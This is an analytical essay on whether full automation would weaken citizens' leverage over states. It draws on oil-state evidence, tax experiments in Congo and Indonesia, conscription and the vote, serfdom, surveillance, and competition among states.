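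Norway puts its oil revenue into a state investment fund, which was worth roughly $2 trillion by 2025. Under a rule parliament adopted, the government aims to spend only the fund's expected return, now set at about 3% a year. Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25% sales tax. They had a working parliament and civil service long before the oil arrived, and the state continued to need their taxes and work.

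The comparison can't show whether Norwegians were protected by their parliament or by the state's need for their work. Full automation would remove that need but leave the parliament in place, and no oil state has been in that situation. Saudi Arabia partly illustrates the reverse, because it began to rely more on taxing its people without offering them national elections. After oil prices fell in 2014, it introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and raised it to 15% in 2020. A new tax evidently doesn't have to lead to representation, at least within a few years.

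Saudi Arabia also counts against the claim that resource-rich states neglect their citizens, though some do. By Ross's figures, Kuwait and Angola relied on oil almost equally in 1995, for about 46% and 45% of output. Kuwait's citizens had free health care and well-paid public jobs, while most Angolans were poor and their country was emerging from one phase of a long civil war. Kuwait could afford to be generous more easily because it had far more oil money for each citizen.

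If AI makes economies much richer, governments will probably treat their citizens more as the Gulf states do than as Angola does. The oil evidence therefore gives much more support to Duvenaud's worry that citizens will lose influence than to Drago and Laine's claim that governments will neglect them.

### Does paying tax make people demand more?

Governments that tax heavily differ from others in many ways, so comparisons between countries can't show whether taxes themselves make citizens more demanding. Experiments give better evidence. In 2016, the government of Kasaï-Central, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, began a property tax campaign in the city of Kananga, where most people had never been asked to pay a formal tax. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods would get the campaign. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared those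 neighbourhoods with the rest.

In the chosen neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house, asked for payment and gave receipts. Elsewhere, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

Weigel then counted how many residents attended a public meeting with officials or left an anonymous assessment of the government in a drop box downtown. Participation rose by about five percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading over an average of eight months between the tax visit and the measurement.

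Weigel thinks bargaining explains the result best. Most comments at the meetings were demands for public services or a more inclusive government in return for future taxes, and one resident asked why anyone should pay when the government did nothing about erosion. People registered as taxpayers were more likely to participate, but those who paid were no more likely to participate than those who didn't. This suggests that people used the prospect of payment as leverage. But the visits may also have convinced residents that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth talking to.

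The campaign was most residents' first encounter with the tax system, so the study can't show whether people stay engaged once taxes become routine, as the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) points out. The study also measured only what citizens did and didn't track whether the government made concessions.

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) directly compared the effects of taxes and windfalls. During a public awareness campaign in Indonesia, Laura Paler varied what 1,863 people learned about the source of government revenue and how much information they received. People were more motivated to monitor and punish governments when they paid taxes, according to *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, the Center for Global Development's announcement of a talk by Paler. FORRT's entry on the paper, in a database of repeated studies, lists an attempt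 to reproduce eight of its claims from Paler's own data and code. The attempt reproduced seven, four of them only approximately, and failed to reproduce one. This checks her calculations but can't show whether people elsewhere would respond in the same way.

The deciding factor may be whether people regard public money as theirs. Alvarado and colleagues (2024) tested this in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees. They kept the size of the local budget the same but varied whether it came from taxes or from mining, and tried to strengthen people's sense of owning it. This was easier with tax money than with mining money, but hard even with tax money when people were barely aware of paying taxes. A government that told its citizens they owned the nation's AI revenue might therefore struggle to make them feel that they did. Alaska's yearly payment to residents from its oil fund is one attempt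 to create that sense of ownership.

All three studies help explain how people start to make demands on a state. Duvenaud worries about people who have made such demands for generations and then stop paying tax on wages. They may keep making demands, as retired people in rich countries do. Retirees pay little tax on work and are among the most reliable voters, although they can point to a lifetime of contributions. The greater danger is that people who no longer pay tax on wages will keep making demands of a government that needs nothing from them, without the option Kananga's residents had of refusing to pay.

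### Where oil is a poor guide

Oil lies in one place, so whoever controls the land can control the income. AI income may be spread over many companies and countries, and its owners can move it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) observes that a few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips and leading AI companies. International companies can shift ownership of software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in places with low taxes.

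Different countries face different dangers. The United States and China might collect enough from AI companies to resemble oil states. A country that imports its AI could lose its taxes on wages while the profits went abroad. Its government would be short of money and would have to cut services even if it wanted to keep them. This would not be a resource curse, which begins with a government that has plenty of money.

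Andersen and Ross's history is also a reason for caution, because oil had no clear effect on democracy in the producing countries while foreign companies kept most of the profits. A clear effect appeared only after governments took the money for themselves. If AI companies kept most of their profits, the resulting threat to citizens would come from the companies' wealth and influence, and we can learn little about that from research on oil-funded governments.

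A government that taxed thousands of companies would have to bargain with their owners, who could threaten to invest elsewhere, just as taxpayers once threatened to withhold money from kings. Rentier state theory would then predict a government that answered to those owners rather than to nobody. The number of people who kept their influence would depend on how widely ownership was shared.

In other respects, oil states may give too hopeful a picture. The Saudi government needs little tax from its citizens, but it still needs soldiers, police officers, teachers and engineers, and it can't be sure that its police would fire on a large crowd of their relatives. Oil revenue leaves these reasons for restraint in place, but machines that did all these jobs would remove them. The good treatment of Gulf citizens therefore doesn't show that people would be treated as well under full automation.

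### How much public revenue comes from work

Most rich countries are far from relying on rents for revenue. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion, of which 49% came from individual income taxes, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from taxes on company profits. Some of the income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so the share that comes from work is between 35% and 84%, probably close to two-thirds. Across the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions made up about 48% of all tax revenue in 2022, and taxes on company profits only about 12%.

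Sales taxes provide much of the rest, and they depend on work too, because most people spend what they earn. Mass unemployment would cut both kinds of revenue and raise the cost of benefits.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood worked out a limit on what a state can raise from wages in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025). As Irwin and colleagues present it, the largest possible revenue from taxing work, as a share of national output, is

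*maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)*

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work falls when people keep less of their pay. The table takes *ε* as 0.5 for illustration, so that a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces taxable work by about 5%. Dividing the revenue by the labour share gives the tax rate needed to raise it.

| Labour share | Tax rate on work that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
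|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

OECD governments collect about 34% of output in taxes. If labour's share of output fell from 60% to 40%, a government would have to take 83% of wages to raise about that much from work alone. At 20%, taking almost all wages would raise only about half as much. A government that wanted to maintain its spending would need another source of revenue long before human work became worthless.

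### Replacing taxes on work

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes, which reach people who live on profits as well as those who live on wages.

A consumption tax helps less if many people have no income except a state payment. Suppose the government pays somebody $20,000 a year and takes 20% of what that person spends. It gets back at most $4,000 and must find the other $16,000 elsewhere. The tax can fund these payments only if other people spend a great deal, and those people would mostly be owners of capital.

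In the second stage, AI systems also use most of what the economy produces, for instance by investing their earnings in more computing. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxation at this stage as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. A government that takes too much now slows the growth of machine capital and has less to tax later. How much it should take depends partly on how much people value income today over income in the future. This analysis is useful to a government that already wants to support its citizens, but it doesn't give a government a reason to want to.

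Irwin and colleagues concentrate on the first stage and propose a *token tax*. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token. A 10% tax on a customer's $1 bill would raise ten cents for the government. The same sentence takes a different number of tokens in different models and languages, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different families of models.

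Irwin and colleagues would make cloud companies, which own the computers that run the models, responsible for checking the bills. A cloud company would first compare the tokens an AI company reported with its own records. If that failed, it would charge tax on a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's inner workings. But some cloud companies make their own models and would be checking themselves, and Irwin and colleagues consider models that customers run on their own machines an unsolved problem.

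The tax has one clear advantage over a tax on profits. The country where people use the AI collects the money, wherever the company is based or books its profits. A country with no AI industry could therefore tax a service that had replaced its own workers.

A token tax would do less to protect jobs or replace taxes on wages. Irwin and colleagues introduce it as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage firms get from replacing people. Yet they would tax only final consumption and exempt services that one business buys from another, so an accountancy firm that replaced its staff with a model might pay nothing on the tokens it used to do the accounts. A tax on all computing would cover this use, but Irwin and colleagues worry that it would discourage innovation more.

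Token taxes also couldn't raise enough in the near term to replace what governments collect from work, though they could supplement higher taxes on profits, capital gains and wealth. US payroll taxes raised about $1.7 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. A 10% token tax would replace them only if final customers spent $17 trillion a year on AI, more than half of the country's output. The rate could be higher, but that would increase the temptation to use untaxed models.

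Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. The timing makes sense, because workers can still strike and governments still need workers' taxes. But a tax collected by a few cloud companies would make the state more like a rentier state. The tax would be easy to run because officials would hardly have to deal with citizens, though the Kananga experiment suggests those dealings help draw people into politics.

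A government could instead spread ownership of AI companies among its citizens and tax them on the income. People would then see the tax they paid and have a reason to ask how it was spent. They would still have less leverage than workers do now. Workers who refuse to work reduce what the state can tax, but if small shareholders refused to pay, the machines would keep running and the state could take the tax directly from the companies.

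## Whether being needed has earned people good treatment

Besides taxes, states have needed soldiers, workers to farm and build, and police and officials to carry out orders. This need sometimes led rulers to treat these people better, as Duvenaud's remark to 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" would suggest. Elsewhere it led them to tie workers to the land or enslave them.

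### Votes in return for fighting

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how dependence can lead to rights. In a 1990 history of European states, he argued that rulers preparing for war had to bargain for recruits, supplies and taxes. In return, they accepted parliaments, courts and limits on their own power. Kulveit and colleagues rely on Tilly when they argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

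But a ruler could have rewarded soldiers with money and kept all the power. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) offers an explanation of why some gave up power instead. In its mathematical model, a rich elite governs and a mass army of ordinary citizens defends the country. The army wins only if enough soldiers fight hard, and the elite can't be sure which soldiers do. The soldiers therefore need something to fight for, such as a promise that the elite will share its income with them.

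Soldiers might not believe that promise, for reasons an invented example can illustrate. Suppose sharing income costs the elite 10 a year, and losing a war would cost it 100. Just after one war, the chance of another in the coming year is 20%. If the elite broke its promise, the soldiers would not fight hard next time, so it would face an expected loss of 20. That is more than the 10 it would save, so it keeps sharing. After a long peace, the chance of war falls to 2% and the expected loss to 2, so the elite saves money by stopping.

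Soldiers who expect this won't fight for a promise of money. A promise of the vote is more convincing, because voters can go on taxing the rich after the danger has passed. The elite will keep that promise if it has to do so soon after the war, while another war still seems likely.

Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that soldiers are most likely to win the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite offers nothing. If it is very large, cheating its soldiers would always be too dangerous for the elite, so the soldiers believe a promise of money and the elite keeps political power. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany built a welfare state before it became a democracy. A state can therefore depend heavily on its soldiers and still give them no political power. By the same reasoning, a government that automated its army and promised its people an income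 would risk much less by breaking that promise, because the people could no longer withhold their effort in a future war.

Ticchi and Vindigni support their theory with the dates when countries gave all adults the vote. Austria did so in 1918, Germany in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. But their list also includes Denmark in 1915, Sweden in 1918 and the Netherlands in 1919, which all stayed neutral in the First World War, although they kept armies ready. In Sweden and the Netherlands, fear that Germany's revolution of November 1918 would spread explains the timing at least as well as a debt to soldiers does.

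Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the bargain more carefully. They studied countries that had not yet given all men the vote, from 1817 onwards. Their data had 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year, and included 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. In countries without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5% a year in war and peace alike. In countries with conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime.

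The wartime result held when Ingesson and colleagues allowed for income, urbanisation, inequality and reliance on oil and minerals, and when they compared each country only with itself. They found no similar effect on votes for women, whom states almost never conscripted, which is what one would expect if fighting earned men the vote. Some individual cases also fit this explanation. In 1917, when Canada needed conscripts and many Canadians opposed conscription, its government gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including female nurses.

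This supports Tilly's bargain, but only in a narrow form. Governments seem to have extended the vote in return for military service only when they were asking men to risk death. States also needed their peacetime conscripts, but the difference between 1.5% and 2.3% is too small to distinguish from chance. The wartime figure is also imprecise because the data include just 47 extensions.

The vote didn't always bring much power. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and the wider move to democracy, which requires free elections and a government that answers to voters or parliament. When Germany unified in 1871, Bismarck gave the vote to all men over 25, but as chancellor he answered to the emperor.

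Many people who served got little or nothing in return. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919 Britain gave a small minority of Indians the vote but extended its wartime powers of detention, and troops under a British general killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar. British women fared better. Ingesson and colleagues say war work was the main reason women got the vote in 1918. But the law excluded women under 30, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories and had to wait another ten years.

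### Schools for obedient citizens

Military need may also explain why states built schools. Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), in *Education and military rivalry*, examined European countries over the past 150 years and a larger group of countries since the Second World War. Investment in education tended to rise with military threats and to be lower in countries with democratic institutions.

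At first sight this is good evidence for Duvenaud's view that dependence on people has protected them more than votes have. Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, also gives votes a small role. Using data on 109 countries over 200 years, she found that, on average, becoming a democracy did little or nothing to expand primary schooling. Central governments typically began to regulate primary schools about a century before their country first became democratic. Ten years before democratisation, more than two-thirds of children were already in school.

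Votes did have some effect on schooling. In about a quarter of the countries that became democracies, most people still lacked access to primary school, and democracy expanded that access. Where most children already had a place, democracy led to more secondary schooling instead. Paglayan attributes this to politicians giving the typical voter what that voter still lacked.

Autocrats built schools for their own reasons, which didn't always serve the pupils. Prussia made schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, long before it had much industry. Its king, Frederick II, wanted schools to teach religion and obedience, and he worried that children who learned too much would leave for the cities to become clerks. In Europe and Latin America, school enrolment also tended to grow faster after civil wars, as frightened elites tried to prevent another rebellion.

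Paglayan accepts that some autocrats did want skilled workers. The Soviet government expanded schools rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s, partly to train workers for its industrial plans. Yet in 1932 and 1933 its seizures of grain helped to cause a famine that killed millions of people, and it let peasants starve even though it needed them to grow its food.

### How scarcity made peasants into serfs

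Being needed has not reliably protected workers. The economist Evsey Domar observed in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that they had often fared worst where they were scarcest. He began with Russia, where peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later.

From the late fifteenth century the rulers of Moscow fought long wars that they could not pay for out of taxes, so they gave their soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But Russia had far more land than people to farm it, especially after it began to conquer the Volga region in 1552. Peasants could leave for better soil or for a richer landlord who offered more. To keep them, a landlord had to let them have nearly everything they produced. The government protected the soldiers' income by gradually taking away the peasants' right to move.

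Domar concluded from this that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work, but not all three at once. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, so no large class of idle landowners developed. Russia had free land and a class of landowners, so the peasants lost their freedom. Domar admitted that his rule could not predict which two a country would end up with, because that depended on what its government did.

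He also rejected the idea that slavery ends because free people work better, since a free worker may produce more than a slave but cost much more to employ.

| | Free worker | Slave |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 100 | 70 |
| Cost of wages or upkeep | 80 | 30 |
| Left for the owner | 20 | 40 |

An owner will free slaves only if the extra output from free workers is greater than their extra cost. Here a free worker produces 30 more than a slave but costs 50 more, so the owner gains 20 by keeping each slave while the country loses 30. This is a problem for Duvenaud's account, in which Western states allowed freedom and private property because these were the best recipe for growth. The people who decide must also gain from the growth, or be forced to accept it.

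But if the population grows until free workers will accept a wage of 35, the owner keeps 65 from each free worker, even if output stays the same, and has no reason to use slaves. Domar expected slavery to die out in this way in societies without technical progress, where people "become free provided they stay poor". By then labour is plentiful and land is scarce, so landowners can live well on rent.

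Full automation could have a similar effect. If machines did nearly all work more cheaply than people, hardly anyone would profit from forced labour, one of the worst things that rulers and employers have done to people. But like Domar's poor free labourers, people would still have to get food and shelter from landowners, and would have little to sell in exchange.

### Needed, but unable to leave

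A shortage of workers gave landlords a reason to coerce people, but not always the power to do it. The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, killed at least a third of the population and made workers scarce, yet English serfdom faded instead of growing harsher. Domar suggested that the landlords were divided. Those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move, and the government made only halfhearted attempts to stop peasants from moving.

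Later economists combined the two outcomes in a single theory. When workers become scarce, their labour is worth more to a landlord, so he has more reason to force them to work. Scarcity also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on whether workers have anywhere else to go.

Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, found that lords in eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, took more forced labour from serfs in villages where workers were harder to replace. They used records from 11,670 villages, all under the same government, and measured how scarce workers were by the amount of land per household. In most villages, 10% more land per household went with 2% to 3.4% more forced labour by people working alone and 5% to 10% more by people working with draught animals.

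Nearby towns hardly helped serfs, although in theory a serf could run away to one and find a job. Only 3% to 4% of people in the Habsburg Empire, which ruled Bohemia, lived in towns of more than 5,000. Townspeople also restricted village crafts that competed with their own.

Lords in Bohemia needed their serfs, which limited how badly they could treat them, but the limit was close to starvation. In villages with much land and few people, serfs needed almost all their time to feed themselves, and a lord who demanded more of it would have starved them. After the Thirty Years War, lords temporarily excused serfs in the emptiest villages from forced labour.

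Being needed protected people only if they were hard to replace. Slave ships brought about two million Africans to Britain's Caribbean colonies, but fewer than 800,000 enslaved people were alive there when Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s. Planters depended completely on enslaved workers, but not on any particular person, because they could buy another. When Britain moved to end the slave trade, some planters began to reward enslaved women for having children.

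Duvenaud's own example, North Korea, also shows how badly a government can treat people it needs. Famine killed at least several hundred thousand people there in the 1990s, including some of the farmers he says the government has to feed, but the government survived.

People who were needed did better when they could also leave, organise or hold back their effort. Landlords had to compete for peasants who could move. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, soldiers win the vote only because, without it, enough of them would stop fighting hard at the same time. One reluctant soldier would not lose a war.

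Workers can hold back effort most effectively when nobody can see them doing it. Bohemian lords could extract more labour from teams of people and animals partly because serfs found animals hard to hide. It is much harder to tell whether an engineer has looked for the best design or stopped at the first one that worked than to see whether someone has ploughed a field, so employers have to give engineers a reason to try. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, suggests that office work and other jobs requiring education further helped liberal democracy. Even skilled workers can be forced to work, though. Andrei Tupolev designed one of the Soviet Union's best bombers of the Second World War while a prisoner.

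This protection could weaken before machines replace anyone. If software can assess an engineer's work minute by minute, an employer or government can more easily coerce the engineer by punishing poor effort, and has less need to reward good effort.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Rulers who need nothing from most of their people still need some of them to control the rest. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police may overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or let others overthrow it, and that individual members of these forces can refuse orders. Civil servants can resist less openly by choosing how strictly to apply rules.

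Two events in 1989 show how much the effect of such decisions can vary. On 9 November an East German official mistakenly announced that people could cross the border at once, and a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse checkpoint in Berlin. The officer in charge, Harald Jäger, couldn't get clear orders and opened the barrier. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters. The Chinese government arrested him, other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

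Ordinary soldiers are a less reliable safeguard against coups than many people hope. In 1961, French conscripts in Algeria helped defeat a generals' revolt against President de Gaulle by refusing to obey their officers. Ingesson and colleagues regard this as an exception. They found that democracies with conscript armies were just as likely to suffer coups as those with professional ones. Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in Chile's in 1973. Some conscripts support a coup, and those who don't will struggle to organise a joint refusal inside an army that works properly. Ingesson and colleagues think officers' attitudes matter more.

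Machines would make refusal rarer because fewer people would have to agree. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) reports that the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of its existence. Together they amounted to roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Page, an economist, points out that a government could instead assign an AI system to every citizen, to read their messages and perhaps listen to their conversations. He also cites research from China showing that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest.

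Automating surveillance would change who does the work as well as what it costs. A government that needs 280,000 people to watch its citizens has to take many who are lazy, frightened or privately sympathetic to those they watch. If it needs only a few hundred to run the machines, it can choose them for their loyalty and pay them well. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, if the state controls them successfully, won't build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience.

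Machines also won't take bribes, which could benefit citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think an automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Human officials have used their discretion to persecute people as well as to spare them. An automated army would have fewer soldiers who might join a coup, but anyone who gained control of the machines would need fewer accomplices. Duvenaud thinks a sudden seizure of power is most likely after a government has automated much of its military. Engineers could design machines to refuse illegal orders, but the government that bought the machines would have a large say in whether engineers did so.

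### Early steps towards automation

Military machines have become very useful in the war in Ukraine, but they still require many people. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and remote-controlled ground vehicles. People steered these machines, and others repaired them and brought them to the front. Ukraine was so short of soldiers that year that it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25.

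A person who steers a drone can refuse to attack. A weapon that selects its own targets removes that decision, although someone still has to send it out. American military policy, as revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban weapons that choose targets, but senior officials must review most of them before the military can develop or use them.

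Governments have found it easier to automate office work, and an Australian scheme known as Robodebt shows what can be lost when they do. Welfare staff used to investigate when someone's reported earnings did not match their tax records, but between 2015 and 2019 the government automated much of this work. A computer spread each person's annual income evenly over the year and compared it with what they had reported every fortnight. Someone who had worked for six months and then honestly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have cheated.

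The scheme wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. A staff member checking a file could have seen that the person had been out of work for half the year, but the software applied the same mistake to everyone. Australians could still challenge the debts in court, and legal action helped to end the scheme, so the harm came from removing one human check while others remained.

### AI on the citizen's side

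Citizens can use AI too, and Page thinks it could strengthen them against politicians and officials. Checking a minister's claims against the evidence, or against what the minister said last year, takes time and expertise that most people don't have. An AI system could do it almost at once. If politicians knew this, they might make fewer false claims.

Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better informed and better at telling true statements from false ones. This eases the fear that AI will mislead voters. But they gained only about as much as people do from an ordinary internet search, so the experiment doesn't show that AI gives voters an advantage they lacked before.

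His example from Brazil is more promising because it involves work that people rarely had time to do. In 2016, activists began using a program called Rosie to check the expenses of members of Brazil's parliament and publish the claims that looked suspicious. The same approach could help people contest decisions by the state. Someone who received a Robodebt letter in 2017 had to work out alone what the computer had done wrong, but an AI system could now explain the mistake and draft an appeal.

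Page says all of this holds only if the systems serve the individuals who use them, and if competition and transparency stop AI companies from slanting what people read. Citizens also need a way to act on what they learn. Rosie could flag a politician's restaurant bill, but voters or prosecutors had to hold the politician accountable. Tools like these could make officials more careful in a country with fair elections and independent courts. Where people have neither, they may learn from an AI system exactly how their government is cheating them and still be no better able to stop it.

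## How strongly competition shapes states and firms

A government that no longer needed its people could still choose to look after them, and a firm's owner could keep staff on out of loyalty. Duvenaud's claim holds only if such institutions lose out to harsher ones, but competition varies in strength from place to place, and many badly run firms and states last for decades.

### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

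Selection can work by *elimination*, when a firm goes bankrupt or one state conquers another. It can also work by *imitation*, when an owner sees a rival's profits and buys the same machines, or by *anticipation*, when leaders change course because they fear falling behind, before any rival has harmed them.

The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic account of how competition eliminates firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that nobody running a firm knows enough about the future to maximise profit, as economists usually assumed firms did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road it was could predict who would get far, without knowing anything about the travellers' reasons. In the same way, firms that happen to make a profit survive, whatever their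 owners intended, and other firms copy their habits.

But Alchian also stressed that a firm needs to make some profit to survive, not the most profit possible. An owner who spends more on staff than necessary can stay in business as long as the firm covers its costs.

Imitation mattered a great deal among states. In early fourteenth-century Europe, three kinds of government competed for the wealth of long-distance trade: territorial states under one sovereign, independent city-states, and leagues of trading cities. The cities did well at first, but by about 1650 the territorial states had displaced them. According to Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, territorial states prevailed only partly because they were better at war. Their rulers could also standardise coins, weights and measures, which made trade cheaper, and could keep promises on behalf of all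 their subjects. A league often couldn't keep its promises, because member cities might ignore its agreements. People therefore moved their loyalty to territorial states or copied them.

This took more than three centuries and depended partly on what merchants wanted. Competition can protect people when institutions compete for them. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) draws on a 1961 study of American cities by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, who argued that neighbouring local governments can provide good services without a central authority because residents can move between them. A town that neglects its residents loses them and their taxes. If machines produced nearly all the income, towns and countries would have more reason to compete for the machines' owners.

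Anticipation is the fastest of the three, because fear of falling behind is enough to trigger it. In 1931, a decade before Germany invaded, Joseph Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten. "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that groups can ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to gain an advantage, and that the others then have to adopt it or risk losing their resources. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, and suggests that the ability to automate labour could become the source of a country's economic competitiveness.

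A leader who believes this may cut spending on people before any rival has gained from doing so. The leader may also be wrong about what makes a country strong, so a harmful policy can spread through fear even when it brings no advantage.

### How a better technology can produce a worse society

Competition has often been good for people, as Duvenaud accepts. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models when competition benefits people and when it doesn't.

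Drago and Laine explain the model in The Intelligence Curse with two diagrams. Each point on a diagram is a possible society, and its position shows how well its people live and how well it competes with other states. Technology determines which societies are possible. Rivalry then rules out those too weak to survive, and people can choose only among the rest.

A new technology makes new kinds of society possible. Life improves if the most competitive of these also treat people well, as eventually happened with industrialisation. But if they treat people badly, life can get worse, even though the technology has also made possible a better society than any before.

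The table uses invented scores out of 100 to show how.

| Society | Possible before the technology? | How well people live | How well it competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, slow-growing | Yes | 80 | 40 |
| Free, with skilled workers | Yes | 70 | 60 |
| Regimented | Yes | 40 | 55 |
| Automated, generous | No | 95 | 80 |
| Automated, modest support | No | 50 | 90 |
| Automated, people sidelined | No | 30 | 100 |

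Suppose some state always adopts the most competitive arrangement, and others survive only if they come within 10 points of it. Before the technology, a society needs a competitiveness score of at least 50 to survive, and the best surviving option for people is the free society, where life scores 70. Afterwards, a society needs 90, and the best surviving option is modest support, where life scores 50. Life in the generous automated society would be better than in any society that existed before, but that society can't survive.

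Now suppose that states can fall 20 points behind and still survive. People could then score 80 in the generous, slow-growing society before the technology, and 95 in the generous automated one after it. The same technology therefore makes people worse off when competition is strict and better off when it is loose. So whether Duvenaud is right depends on how far an institution can lag behind its rivals and survive, and on how far generosity would set it back.

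### Bronze and iron

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe take some of their examples from ancient warfare. As The Intelligence Curse retells them, bronze made excellent weapons but was so scarce that a ruler could equip only a few warriors. This elite fought from chariots and dominated both the battlefield and society. Once smiths learned to work iron, which was much more common, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread to more people, and economic inequality fell.

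Archaeology supports part of this story. Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron* describes how a few kingdoms in Bronze Age Greece gave way to hundreds of city-states, with at least a fifty-fold rise in the number of independent communities on the mainland and the Aegean islands. Iron allowed small communities to field effective armies. But the palace kingdoms of Greece and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey collapsed around 1200 BC, before iron weapons were common, so iron can't have been the only cause.

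Iron helped to break up kingdoms in one period but accompanied larger and more complex states in another. The Assyrians equipped large armies with it and built the biggest empire the region had yet seen. Horsemen from the steppes, armed with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows, pushed farming states to raise bigger armies of their own. Researchers who compared societies across the world and over thousands of years found that military technology and agriculture best predicted when societies would grow more complex. One of them, Romain Wacziarg, told UCLA Anderson Review that cavalry and iron weapons mattered most among the military technologies.

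Military AI could resemble bronze if it depended on scarce chips that only a few governments could get. Cheap drones look more like iron, since even a small country or a rebel group can buy thousands. But iron spread power among ordinary people both because it was cheap and because an iron weapon needed somebody to hold it. A cheap weapon that works without a soldier might spread power among many governments and armed groups without giving any to the people they rule. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a speculative online essay, raises this possibility, arguing that modern weapons have been so expensive that only states with broad public support could afford enough of them, and that mass-produced smart weapons may change that. The first claim is doubtful, since the Soviet Union kept up with the United States in nuclear weapons for decades without holding a free election.

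### How often states die

War was once a powerful form of selection. It caused 10% to 60% of male deaths in small-scale societies, according to estimates cited in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, and it was a major reason whole groups disappeared.

Modern states are much safer than earlier ones. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed at some time since 1816 and found that 66 had died, about three-quarters by violence. Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Fazal attributes the decline partly to a norm against conquest, which grew stronger after the Second World War.

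Even before 1945, conquest was a poor indicator of how well a state was run. Fazal found that buffer states, which lay between two rivals, were the most likely to die. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1939 because it lay between Germany and the Soviet Union, and a smaller welfare budget is unlikely to have saved it. Elimination of this kind does little to spread efficient government, because location can decide whether a state survives, however well it is run.

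Today a state can also lag far behind others without collapsing. South Korea has been far richer than North Korea for half a century, and both still exist. East Germany did disappear in 1990, but largely because its people wanted to live as West Germans did. This form of selection favoured the country that treated people better.

Russia's attempt since 2022 to take over much of Ukraine shows that the norm against conquest can weaken. Unless conquest becomes common again, competitive pressure on states has to come mainly from imitation and anticipation.

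### Does rivalry make governments adopt technology?

*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, offers the best evidence on anticipation. New technology usually has opponents, including established firms that lobby against it and workers who worry about losing their jobs. Governments can side with these groups by banning the technology, taxing it or granting a monopoly to an older industry. Milner and Solstad argue that governments are less willing to do this when they fear other countries.

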